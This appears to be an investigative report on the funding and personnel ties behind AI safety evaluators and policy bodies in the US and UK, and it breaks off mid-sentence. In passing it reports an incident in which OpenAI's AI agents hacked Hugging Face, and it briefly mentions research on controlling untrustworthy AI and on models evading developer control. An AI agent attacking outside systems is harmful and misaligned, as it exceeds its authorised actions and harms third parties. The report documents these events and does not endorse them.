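METR was founded in 2023 and had about 30 staff in April 2026. It says it "has not accepted funding from AI companies". Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED. The other supporters it names include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. Some of its money comes through funds close to effective altruism, such as Longview's and Tallinn's. METR gives no amounts, and its list ends with "many others", so an outsider can't work out who its largest donor is. Of Tallinn's $548,000, $428,000 depended on METR raising matching money elsewhere.

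METR does accept free use of AI companies' models. It describes the "free tokens" (units of text that a model reads or writes, for which other customers pay) as significant, and uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a *New York Times* article reprinted in The Star, reports that METR gets the tokens in exchange for helping the companies test their models. The tokens don't pay anyone's salary, but METR would struggle to replace them. A donor could make up for a lost grant, but only the developer can give access to a model it hasn't released, and it could stop cooperating if it resented a report.

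In an appeal for donations, METR co-founder Beth Barnes listed free access among the organization's conflicts of interest and wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". She also disclosed that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. According to its *Why donate?*, METR can no longer accept donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct.

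Apollo Research, another evaluator, takes nearly the opposite approach and generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a market rate, because it thinks evaluation should grow into an ordinary industry. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it refuses fees that depend on the result, takes no grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and removes staff with a financial interest from the evaluation concerned. These rules address the obvious ways a client could buy a favourable result, but Apollo, like any firm that wants repeat business, still faces a milder pressure to please its clients.

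Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and builds tests, publishes the most useful accounts of its funding. Its *Funders* page lists donations of $70,000 or more with dates and amounts. Coefficient Giving's donations since 2022 total $47.8 million, about 96% of the roughly $50.1 million for which the page gives a figure. Epoch AI also does contract work for AI companies, including a mathematics test it developed for OpenAI, and invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. So it has both ties that critics complain about, to a single philanthropic donor and to the industry. But it does not lobby or recommend policies, and it asks partners for full editorial independence over anything it can publish.

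| Organisation | Main known donors | Largest donor's share | Money or help from AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Audacious Project, foundations, individuals | Not stated | No money; free model access |
| Apollo Research | Not stated in its conflict policy | Not stated | Fees at market rates |
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | About 96% of itemised donations | Fees for contract work |
| Redwood Research | Coefficient Giving | Not stated | Not stated |
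| GovAI | Coefficient Giving, Tallinn and others | Not stated | Not stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Coefficient Giving and others | Not stated | Not stated |

Redwood Research studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be untrustworthy. It received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and the funder's staff have since recommended more than $70 million over two years. Smith asked Berger whether organisations like Redwood would exist without philanthropy. "That specific infrastructure clearly would not", Berger answered. He added that governments had set up safety institutes but had trouble keeping staff.

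### The ties that critics cite

The oldest of these ties is a $30 million grant that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI in 2017, according to Scribner. Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board at the time of the grant. He is married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and later went to work there. The grant is hard to reconcile with the view that these donors want to stop AI, since it helped fund a company that builds it. It fits better with Williams's complaint that the movement is too close to the industry.

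In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, and OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood to find out what had happened. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano. This tie drew more attention than any other in September, when Christiano joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI. He had led alignment research at the company from 2017 to 2021, and he founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where METR began as a project.

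A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. If so, the investigator's spouse was not helping to govern the company during the investigation. The answer doesn't establish whether OpenAI and Christiano were already discussing the appointment, and it doesn't address his earlier career there. None of this shows that the findings were wrong.

Christiano was also a senior adviser at the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The precaution is sensible, but it means the government can't use one of its most prominent experts for the work he is best known for.

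People also move between the funder, the evaluators and the companies. Ajeya Cotra, who now works for METR, led Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety programme in 2024, according to her METR profile. An earlier profile at Redwood Research lists her as a Redwood board member while she led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on technical AI safety. Coefficient Giving's account describes Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, as Redwood's chief scientist, and METR's website lists him among its technical staff. An Anthropic employee recently left for METR. Berger mentions in his letter that his wife works at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers that Coefficient Giving has supported since 2019.

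AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the companies are well suited to evaluating models. Both points are true, since few people have trained a frontier model and those who have know where to look for problems. But funders have also shaped the field's membership by spending ten years choosing whom to train. MATS reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security, and Berger writes that they make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the largest companies and government institutes.

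Booz Allen, a large defence contractor, also tests AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained to Curi that many existing tests measure only performance and neglect, for example, how often a model writes vulnerable software. That kind of experience would help with many parts of a safety standard, though perhaps less with judging whether a model could evade its developer's control.

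### The money spent on elections

Donors with an interest in lighter regulation have put their money into politics. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) finds that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the November midterms. That total includes money from Anthropic, which wants more regulation, and excludes spending on lobbying.

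The largest network is Leading the Future, which wants one federal framework to override stricter state laws. It had raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker of campaign money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm, gave a combined $50 million. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave a combined $25 million. These four people supplied about 93% of the disclosed money, so the network has a narrower donor base than AI safety philanthropy does.

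The network's own count is higher, at more than $140 million for itself and its affiliates by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Election filings don't show where all of this money came from, because one affiliate, Build American AI, is a nonprofit that need not disclose its donors.

Public First is on the other side, and its committees support candidates who favour AI safety rules. Its parent nonprofit received $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The nonprofit can also keep its other donors secret. According to Citation Needed's *Networks*, Public First had spent $20.8 million by July and Leading the Future had spent $24.7 million, so the two were much closer in spending than in fundraising. Anthropic, the main known funder of the campaign for regulation, is itself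 an AI developer, whatever connections its founders have with effective altruism.

Much of the money went into one contest. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises an investigation by *The Intercept*, reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and was running for Congress. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June. The industry's side did badly in November. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI committees lost, and that the committees' biggest general-election bet failed in South Carolina.

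Coefficient Giving's AI commitments for 2025 alone were more than four times what Leading the Future has disclosed raising for the whole election. This somewhat supports the critics, since it shows that safety funders are not poor outsiders facing a rich lobby. But the two sums are not directly comparable, because election committees buy advertisements and oppose particular candidates, while most of the grants pay for researchers and computing.

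### How much of the field EA-linked donors fund

On any reasonable definition, donors with ties to effective altruism provide a large majority of the philanthropic funding. Coefficient Giving alone accounts for 75% of the 2025 giving by the six largest philanthropic funders, or 72% using its own lower figure. If every funder in the table except Schmidt Sciences and the OpenAI Foundation is counted as having such ties, their combined share is 98% in 2025 and about 85% in 2026. These are upper limits, and the true share is probably lower because some of these donors would reject the label.

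Those shares count only philanthropy, and much AI safety work has other funding. The bulletin does not cover governments' own testing budgets or AI companies' own safety teams. Governments also pay outside groups. METR has a contract with the European AI Office, and Epoch AI has advised both that office and a British ministry. AI companies also fund some outside research. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropies in a fund of just over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

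The companies' own teams are probably the largest omission. Berger writes that some of the people he tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a large AI company. At $2 million each, 200 such researchers would cost $400 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving committed to AI in 2025. If companies and governments together spent as much on safety in 2026 as the six philanthropic funders expect to, Coefficient Giving would provide about 29% of total spending, and all EA-linked donors together would provide at most 42%. If companies and governments spent three times as much as the six funders, those figures would be 14% and 21%.

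Nobody can choose between those cases without knowing what the companies and governments spend. Any grants that Coefficient Giving does not publish are also unknown, as are the sizes of donations to METR and the value of the free computing it receives. Even if the shares of spending were known, they would be a poor guide to who writes the rules, because a company may employ hundreds of safety researchers without sending any to a standards committee.

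## What did reporters find in Washington and London?

In 2023, reporters in Washington and London began tracing people, because grant totals don't show who writes the rules for AI. They found that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was paying for aides to senators who worked on AI legislation. They also found that researchers at a think tank it funded had helped draft a presidential order, and that people from the effective altruism movement were advising the British government. No reporter showed that any of these people had written a limit that a model must meet before release.

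### Fellows in the Senate

In October 2023, Politico published the best known of these investigations, Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy "effectively created in 2022".

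Some of the fellows worked for senators who were shaping AI legislation. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had recently proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI, and Blumenthal had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. When senators met technology executives and researchers behind closed doors that September, photographs showed at least two Horizon fellows in the room.

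What the fellows did in these offices is less clear. Heinrich's office told Bordelon its fellow always worked under senior staff. Young's office said its fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking" and worked mostly on biotechnology. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said the committee's fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law that subsidises American chip-making. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan. That placement matters most for the charge, because a licence that depends on proof of safety is an affirmative safety requirement.

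Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Bordelon that licensing would entrench the leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had ties to Moskovitz. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, answered that rules for frontier models would burden those companies and spare startups. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt licensing, but Jack Clark of Anthropic had opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Anthropic's opposition counts against any suggestion that the donor's network was promoting licences as a favour to both companies.

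Fortune (2023) said Bordelon's article described an organisation "covertly wielding influence across Washington". "Covertly" is too strong, since Bordelon took many of the placements from Horizon's own website. Still, a voter who learned that a senator's aide was a Horizon fellow would have had to look up who funded Horizon. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the arrangement looked like an attempt to mask the connection.

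Open Philanthropy had also published the names of the 15 fellows in the first class. Ten went to think tanks, three to agencies and two to Congress, fewer than a reader of the headline might expect. Five of the 15 worked on biosecurity rather than AI. Three had worked at research centres concerned with catastrophic or long-term risk, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. At least two had worked on bias or fairness in AI, and one of them had been an organiser for Data for Black Lives. That group later helped hold a briefing in Congress on AI and civil rights, as part of an effort to build a counterweight to Open Philanthropy's network.

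### How a Horizon fellowship works

When the programme began, Open Philanthropy advertised it under its own name and asked for applicants with an interest or expertise in "the long-term societal impacts of AI", biosecurity and related technologies. Candidates sent in essays and a statement of motivation, and outside advisers helped to judge them.

Levine told Bordelon that Open Philanthropy took no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, because Horizon's founders ran the programme as its consultants. But Open Philanthropy had chosen the consultants who selected the fellows, and a fellow could stay for a second term only if both Open Philanthropy and the host office agreed.

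Horizon now runs the selection as a separate organisation. Applicants go through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Successful applicants get roughly ten weeks of part-time training in policymaking. They then approach the offices that interest them, with introductions and coaching from Horizon, and the offices decide whom to accept. The host office supervises the fellow's work, and Horizon pays the fellow. In 2023 most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000 and recent graduates earned $70,000, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023).

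Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, says the programme is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon turns down donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. But Bordelon found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic ...", though it also said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Horizon's page on the fellowship no longer contained the wording about shared interests.

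Even without screening, the mix of fellows would depend on who applies. The effective altruism movement's own opportunities board lists the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "Global catastrophic risks", where people who already worry about such risks will see it. Binghamton, a public university in New York, advertises the same fellowship to its students as a way into a government technology career. Figures on how many applicants and fellows come through each route would help settle the matter.

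A donor who wants more people in government with a certain interest would not need to ask for a policy outcome either, so Horizon's rule about donations would not cover that kind of influence. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon had spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, so the 2023 money would have paid for more than four years at that rate. Horizon has other donors, but Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what portion of the funding came from Open Philanthropy.

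### Ethics rules and older fellowships

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work temporarily in government. Those who join a federal agency this way must obey the same conflict-of-interest law as ordinary officials, which bars them from working on matters that affect their own finances or their employer's. In the House of Representatives, ethics guidance lets offices host fellows paid by an outside sponsor if the fellows' duties do not benefit the sponsor, other than by adding to the fellows' knowledge.

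These rules mainly cover money, so they do little about the problem the critics describe. Horizon sells nothing and would not profit from a licensing bill that one of its fellows helped to write. Moskovitz did own part of Anthropic, but he funded the fellow's employer, and a rule about an employer's finances would not ordinarily cover a donor's investments. He told Bordelon that any returns would go back into philanthropy. In 2025 he transferred the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. The transfer removed most of the financial conflict but did not change the intellectual commitment.

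Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, wanted a much stricter rule. He told Bordelon that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests. That rule would have kept Horizon's fellows from working on AI bills.

It would also have caused problems for fellowships that few people object to. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973. Scientific societies pay for many of the fellows, and some of those societies lobby for research budgets. TechCongress runs a similar programme for technologists. Zwetsloot and Levine both cited these programmes in Horizon's defence.

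Horizon's fellowships operate like the older science fellowships but are narrower. The older programs draw on many disciplines and sponsors, so no single society's opinions dominate. Horizon concentrates on AI and biotechnology, and it began with one donor that had strong views on both.

Congress is short of technical help. Open Philanthropy noted that 100 offices were interested in 30 science fellows in 2019 and that TechCongress received seven placement offers per fellow in 2020. An office that needs help this much has little reason to ask hard questions about a free expert. Zwetsloot himself told Bordelon that government ought to have its own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower it.

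By 2025 the programme had spread well beyond one party. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and others at the Defense and Commerce departments, the White House and the conservative Heritage Foundation. One fellow had worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Another had studied export controls at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them.

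The newspaper also noted that Jim Banks, a Republican senator who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to put American buyers of advanced chips ahead of foreign ones. His office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had helped with it. Many Republicans want to keep advanced chips from China for military reasons, so Banks could easily have introduced the bill without Horizon's influence. The newspaper added that some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation.

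In *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, the charity evaluator Founders Pledge reports that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge presents this as a success, while the Examiner's reporter treats it as a way for a one-year placement to become lasting influence, and both descriptions fit the facts.

### RAND and President Biden's order

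RAND is a research institute that has advised the American government since the 1940s. Bordelon called Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive in 2023, "a luminary in the effective altruist community". Matheny had founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and worked in the Biden White House, and in September 2023 he joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

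Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to spend at Matheny's discretion, and he put it towards a policy training programme and a research fund. It gave $10 million for biosecurity in May and, in October, another $10.5 million to spend at his discretion, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. The three grants came to $26 million in one year. RAND told Bordelon that strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis.

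In April, the same month as the gift, Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist and well-known effective altruist, emailed a detailed plan for licensing AI developers to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He wrote that he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties. He described it as "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND later said this was because the plan was not final. The email is the closest Bordelon's findings come to showing someone in the network proposing a specific rule to the people who write laws.

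Bordelon wrote about RAND again in December 2023, this time about its role in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarized the findings in a September 2024 letter to Matheny. According to Cruz, Politico had reported that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4, which dealt with the most powerful models. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee.

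Cruz's letter is partisan. It wrongly describes Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of the AI companies, and it treats the order as a plan to censor Americans. But RAND does not deny taking part, and the dispute is about how much it wrote. According to Cruz, a RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. In 2025 RAND told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, though its researchers had supplied technical expertise on request.

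The six matching recommendations are weaker evidence than the drafts. The official gave that testimony on September 19, and Biden signed the order on October 30. The White House had probably settled much of the text before the testimony, so the testimony may have followed the order's contents instead of shaping them. RAND's people evidently had access to the drafting and some success with it, but Biden did not create the licensing system that Alstott had proposed in April, which was the measure closest to an affirmative safety requirement.

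The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used records released under the Freedom of Information Act to show that Matheny, while at the White House, had brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of the center's funding. Buchanan then helped design restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged President Trump to keep.

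Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month. He told the newspaper that he followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The newspaper cautioned that donors often choose people who already agree with them. Such donors can still have influence without changing anyone's mind, because funding a research centre for years can increase the number of experts who share their outlook. A president who needs an expert quickly is then more likely to hire one of them.

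### The dispute at the standards agency

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency for measurement and technical standards, was a more direct concern for anyone worried about who decides what is safe. It had just acquired the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of the Commerce Department's present AI testing centre. On December 14, 2023, three Republicans and three Democrats from the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director about the institute's plans to fund outside research. They complained that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and had not benefited from criticism by subject experts, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023). VentureBeat reported that the complaint centred on a possible grant to RAND.

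This criticism is stronger than most because it concerns how researchers check one another's work. A field whose members mainly cite and review their friends can go wrong even if no donor influences it. The letter is also weak evidence that a fellowship doesn't buy an office's loyalty, since the House Science Committee was hosting a Horizon fellow when Bordelon's article appeared two months earlier.

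In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the institute. According to the story, which cited at least two anonymous sources, they feared that his association with effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity and were angry that the Commerce Secretary had rushed the hiring. Christiano got the job the next month, and Ars Technica could find no public sign that anyone at NIST was considering leaving. The Commerce Department does not comment on staffing, so nobody outside knows how many people objected.

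Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" to test models for dangers such as biological weapons. He also said he understood the staff's apprehension, because NIST was used to well-grounded measurement and the new institute had to evaluate hypothetical risks.

Christiano's job was to design and run tests of frontier models, which was closer to writing a safety standard than any Horizon fellowship was. The government had few resources to attract other candidates. Schumer announced that the new institute would get up to $10 million, well under half of what Open Philanthropy had given RAND in 2023.

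### The British taskforce and UK AISI

Christiano also appeared in the London reporting. Rishi Sunak's government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 with an initial £100 million, and the taskforce helped prepare that November's international AI safety summit. In September, Politico's European edition published an article about the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak's AI agenda. The next month, Bordelon wrote that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "now largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI.

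The Citizens, a journalistic nonprofit, examined four people connected with the taskforce. It found that in 2017, when Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI, Christiano worked for OpenAI, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and lived with Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky. By 2023, Karnofsky was advising Christiano's Alignment Research Center, one of the organisations working with the taskforce. David Krueger, a researcher on the taskforce, had received about $2.3 million from funders linked to effective altruism. The Citizens listed those grants but did not say what they paid for, and research grants commonly pay for students and computers.

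The other two had ties mainly to industry. Matt Clifford, who represented Sunak in preparing the summit, had co-founded an investment company whose backers included two founders of DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's most respected researchers, directed an institute in Montreal that had received about $10 million from Google since 2016. The Citizens concluded that big technology companies and effective altruism had together put far-off risks on the agenda. It did not show how they had done this, and Google's grants to Bengio's institute began long before the taskforce was conceived.

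The taskforce's advisory board also included the head of GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency), a deputy national security adviser and a senior doctor. The Citizens did not discuss any of them, so a reader of its investigation would overestimate how much of the board came from the two groups it criticised.

The questions about disclosure were better founded. The government said that all appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* reports that the department did not respond when The Citizens asked what this meant in practice and whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI. A published register of interests would have shown whether he did.

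The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It hired people from AI companies, universities and the research centres that effective altruist donors support. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had worked at GovAI and OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI. Irving's new organisation, Resolution, has since received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. The British institute is publicly funded, so a donor who disliked its findings could not cut its budget, though donors can fund other places for its staff to work.

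In February 2025 the Labour government renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Citizens had complained in 2023 that a preoccupation with catastrophe was crowding out problems like biased algorithms, but the institute's remit excluded bias more explicitly under Labour than it had under the Conservatives. Some of the original advisers may have helped to set that direction, but the new government had its own reason to keep to it, which was national security.

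UK AISI currently has no power to approve, reject or delay a model's release, and the developer makes that decision. Developers voluntarily give it access to their models, often before launch, and it tests the models and tells the developers what it found. It can embarrass a company by publishing results, but the company can then decline to cooperate next time. But its staff write tests and decide which dangers to look for, so their outlook affects what governments learn about AI.

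### Tracing links between people

The Stanford Review's October 2026 investigation used the same method as the 2023 reporters but relied much more on personal connections. Wang linked the July letter from AI company employees to effective altruism through the jobs, forum accounts and donations of people who helped with it.

One way to judge such a link is to ask what would have changed without it. The letter would probably have been the same if Page Hedley of Guidelight had never opened an account on the movement's forum. His old job at Longview Philanthropy is better evidence of his views. Bankman-Fried's gift to Longview is almost no evidence about him, because Hedley worked there only from 2024 to 2025, after Bankman-Fried's fund had collapsed.

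Some of the links are indirect. Hedley advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which Wang notes gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. For that money to have affected the letter, the donor would have had to press the institute, the institute to press Hedley, and Hedley to change what the employees wrote. Wang offers no evidence for any of these steps.

Guidelight and Encode AI's work on the letter is a much stronger link, since without their help the letter might have come later or gathered fewer signatures. Tallinn's fund supported Encode, so he paid an organisation that did part of the work, which counts as influence even if he never mentioned the letter. Some of the Washington reporting also shows influence by this test. Without Horizon's money, Heinrich would have had to find or pay for another aide, and without RAND's drafts some of Section 4 might have read differently.

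Wang also connects the network to Congress. On July 23, two days after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents, the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced an amended version of his FRONTIER Act. Anthropic ranks second among Lieu's campaign funding sources for 2025–26 and first among Obernolte's. American companies may not give directly to federal candidates, so such rankings add up gifts from a company's employees and its political committee. The rankings suggest that Anthropic's people can get a meeting with both men.

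The reporters' findings do not show that the money produced the bills. Lieu cited the attack as his reason, which would be enough for many legislators. Obernolte was one of the six members of Congress who told NIST in 2023 that the safety field was too self-referential. His views may have changed since, but he was not initially an ally of the community that Wang says was coordinating the campaign.

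### Access, agenda and authorship

The Washington and London reports show that people with ties to effective altruism had access to lawmakers and officials, held jobs near them and helped put catastrophic risk on their agenda. After hearing Alstott and other witnesses in September 2023, Senator Mitt Romney said they had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". A group that helps decide which dangers legislators worry about can affect which harms a later standard covers, even if it drafts none of the text.

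Writing a binding safety criterion is a different matter, and the closest case in this reporting is Section 4 of Biden's order. It required developers training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which was more than any model was then known to have used, to inform the government and report the results of their safety tests. The order set no score that a model had to reach, so a developer could report bad results and release the model anyway. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

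A reporter trying to show that a fellow or a donor had written a pass mark would need a draft containing the number, a record of who proposed it, and a rule that made it binding. Bordelon's reporting on Alstott's licensing plan and RAND's drafts for the White House came close to providing the first two. Neither country had a binding rule, because neither NIST nor UK AISI could stop a company from releasing a model that had failed one of their tests.

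## Who is actually writing AI safety standards?

AI companies mostly write the standards themselves. No law in force in the United States or the European Union fixes a level of risk that a frontier model must stay below. California and the EU require large developers to write safety frameworks, but each developer chooses its own limits, and US federal arrangements are voluntary. Experts with ties to effective altruism helped draft the European text and supplied some of the ideas behind the companies' frameworks, so they have influenced the form of the rules, but they have had much less say over where the limits are set.

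### The Commerce Department's testing centre

An official American standard would most likely come from the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and has since renamed it again to match the president's preferred term for AI.

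CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Coefficient Giving granted a single research organisation, Resolution, $160 million, which is 16 times CAISSI's annual budget.

It has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and replaced him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a department official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* says he held the post for four days and lost it because of his ties to Anthropic. According to MeriTalk, which cites the *Washington Post*,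 the White House removed him after realising that he had worked there.

If the press accounts are right, the administration dropped a candidate over ties to Anthropic. The accounts don't give effective altruism as the reason. The Pentagon was in open conflict with Anthropic that spring and had declared it a "supply chain risk to national security", which would be enough to explain the decision. By September, though, Trump's allies were treating Anthropic and effective altruism as nearly the same thing, and a candidate with a background like Burns's would probably have fared no better then.

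His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. In April the Commerce Department said Fall would bring "the scientific leadership needed" for America to lead the world in evaluating models. He resigned in July, and an official then said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, who had taken charge of CAISI's parent agency, NIST, only three weeks earlier, became acting director as well. The department promised a permanent director within weeks, but there still wasn't one in early November.

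CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research. In August members of Congress began asking why it no longer released reports on how safely AI systems were performing. Published tests matter to both sides of the dispute because they are the best way to find out whether the government's experts are too strict, too lenient or about right. Without them, critics who suspect bias can only examine the testers' backgrounds.

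The White House has been taking closer control of CAISSI. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would work under Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News, two former officials said CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

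Some critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Either could happen. But Sankar and Dossier objected to private experts making public decisions, and control by elected officials is roughly what they wanted, so the change partly addresses their complaint. It would do so more fully if the public could see what the officials decide.

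For now, CAISI's staff draft the tests, taxpayers fund them, and the president's appointees control the leadership and, increasingly, the staff. The results are not binding. Paul Christiano, the best-known person at the centre with ties to effective altruism, is to take no part in its model evaluations.

### The federal framework and the White House accord

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. In August, his administration followed it with a voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models before release. CAISI takes part in the testing. The administration has kept the framework confidential. On September 9, a coalition of AI policy advocates asked the president to publish it, arguing in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that rules for reviewing these systems "must be public".

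An outsider therefore can't tell which risks the reviewers test for or what they count as a bad result. The administration drafted the framework and government staff carry out the reviews, so the people with the most discretion over it are officials who have spent much of the year attacking effective altruism. The process is voluntary, but some companies changed their launch plans or limited access to new models while they dealt with government reviews and export rules, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*. The same article reports that the White House set up a separate clearinghouse, "Gold Eagle", to find security flaws and manage access to certain advanced models, and did not list the testing centre among the participating agencies.

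The government's most forceful intervention relied on a different power, export controls. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the government imposed them in June, leading Anthropic to take models offline entirely. According to the White House, the dispute began when officials learned that Anthropic had made its Mythos model available to a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Officials acted because of who had access to the model, and they did not have to show that it had failed a safety test. The Trump administration used trade law to stop a company's product, which critics fear unelected experts would do through a safety standard.

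On September 29 the president announced a broader agreement. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence carries the signatures of leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

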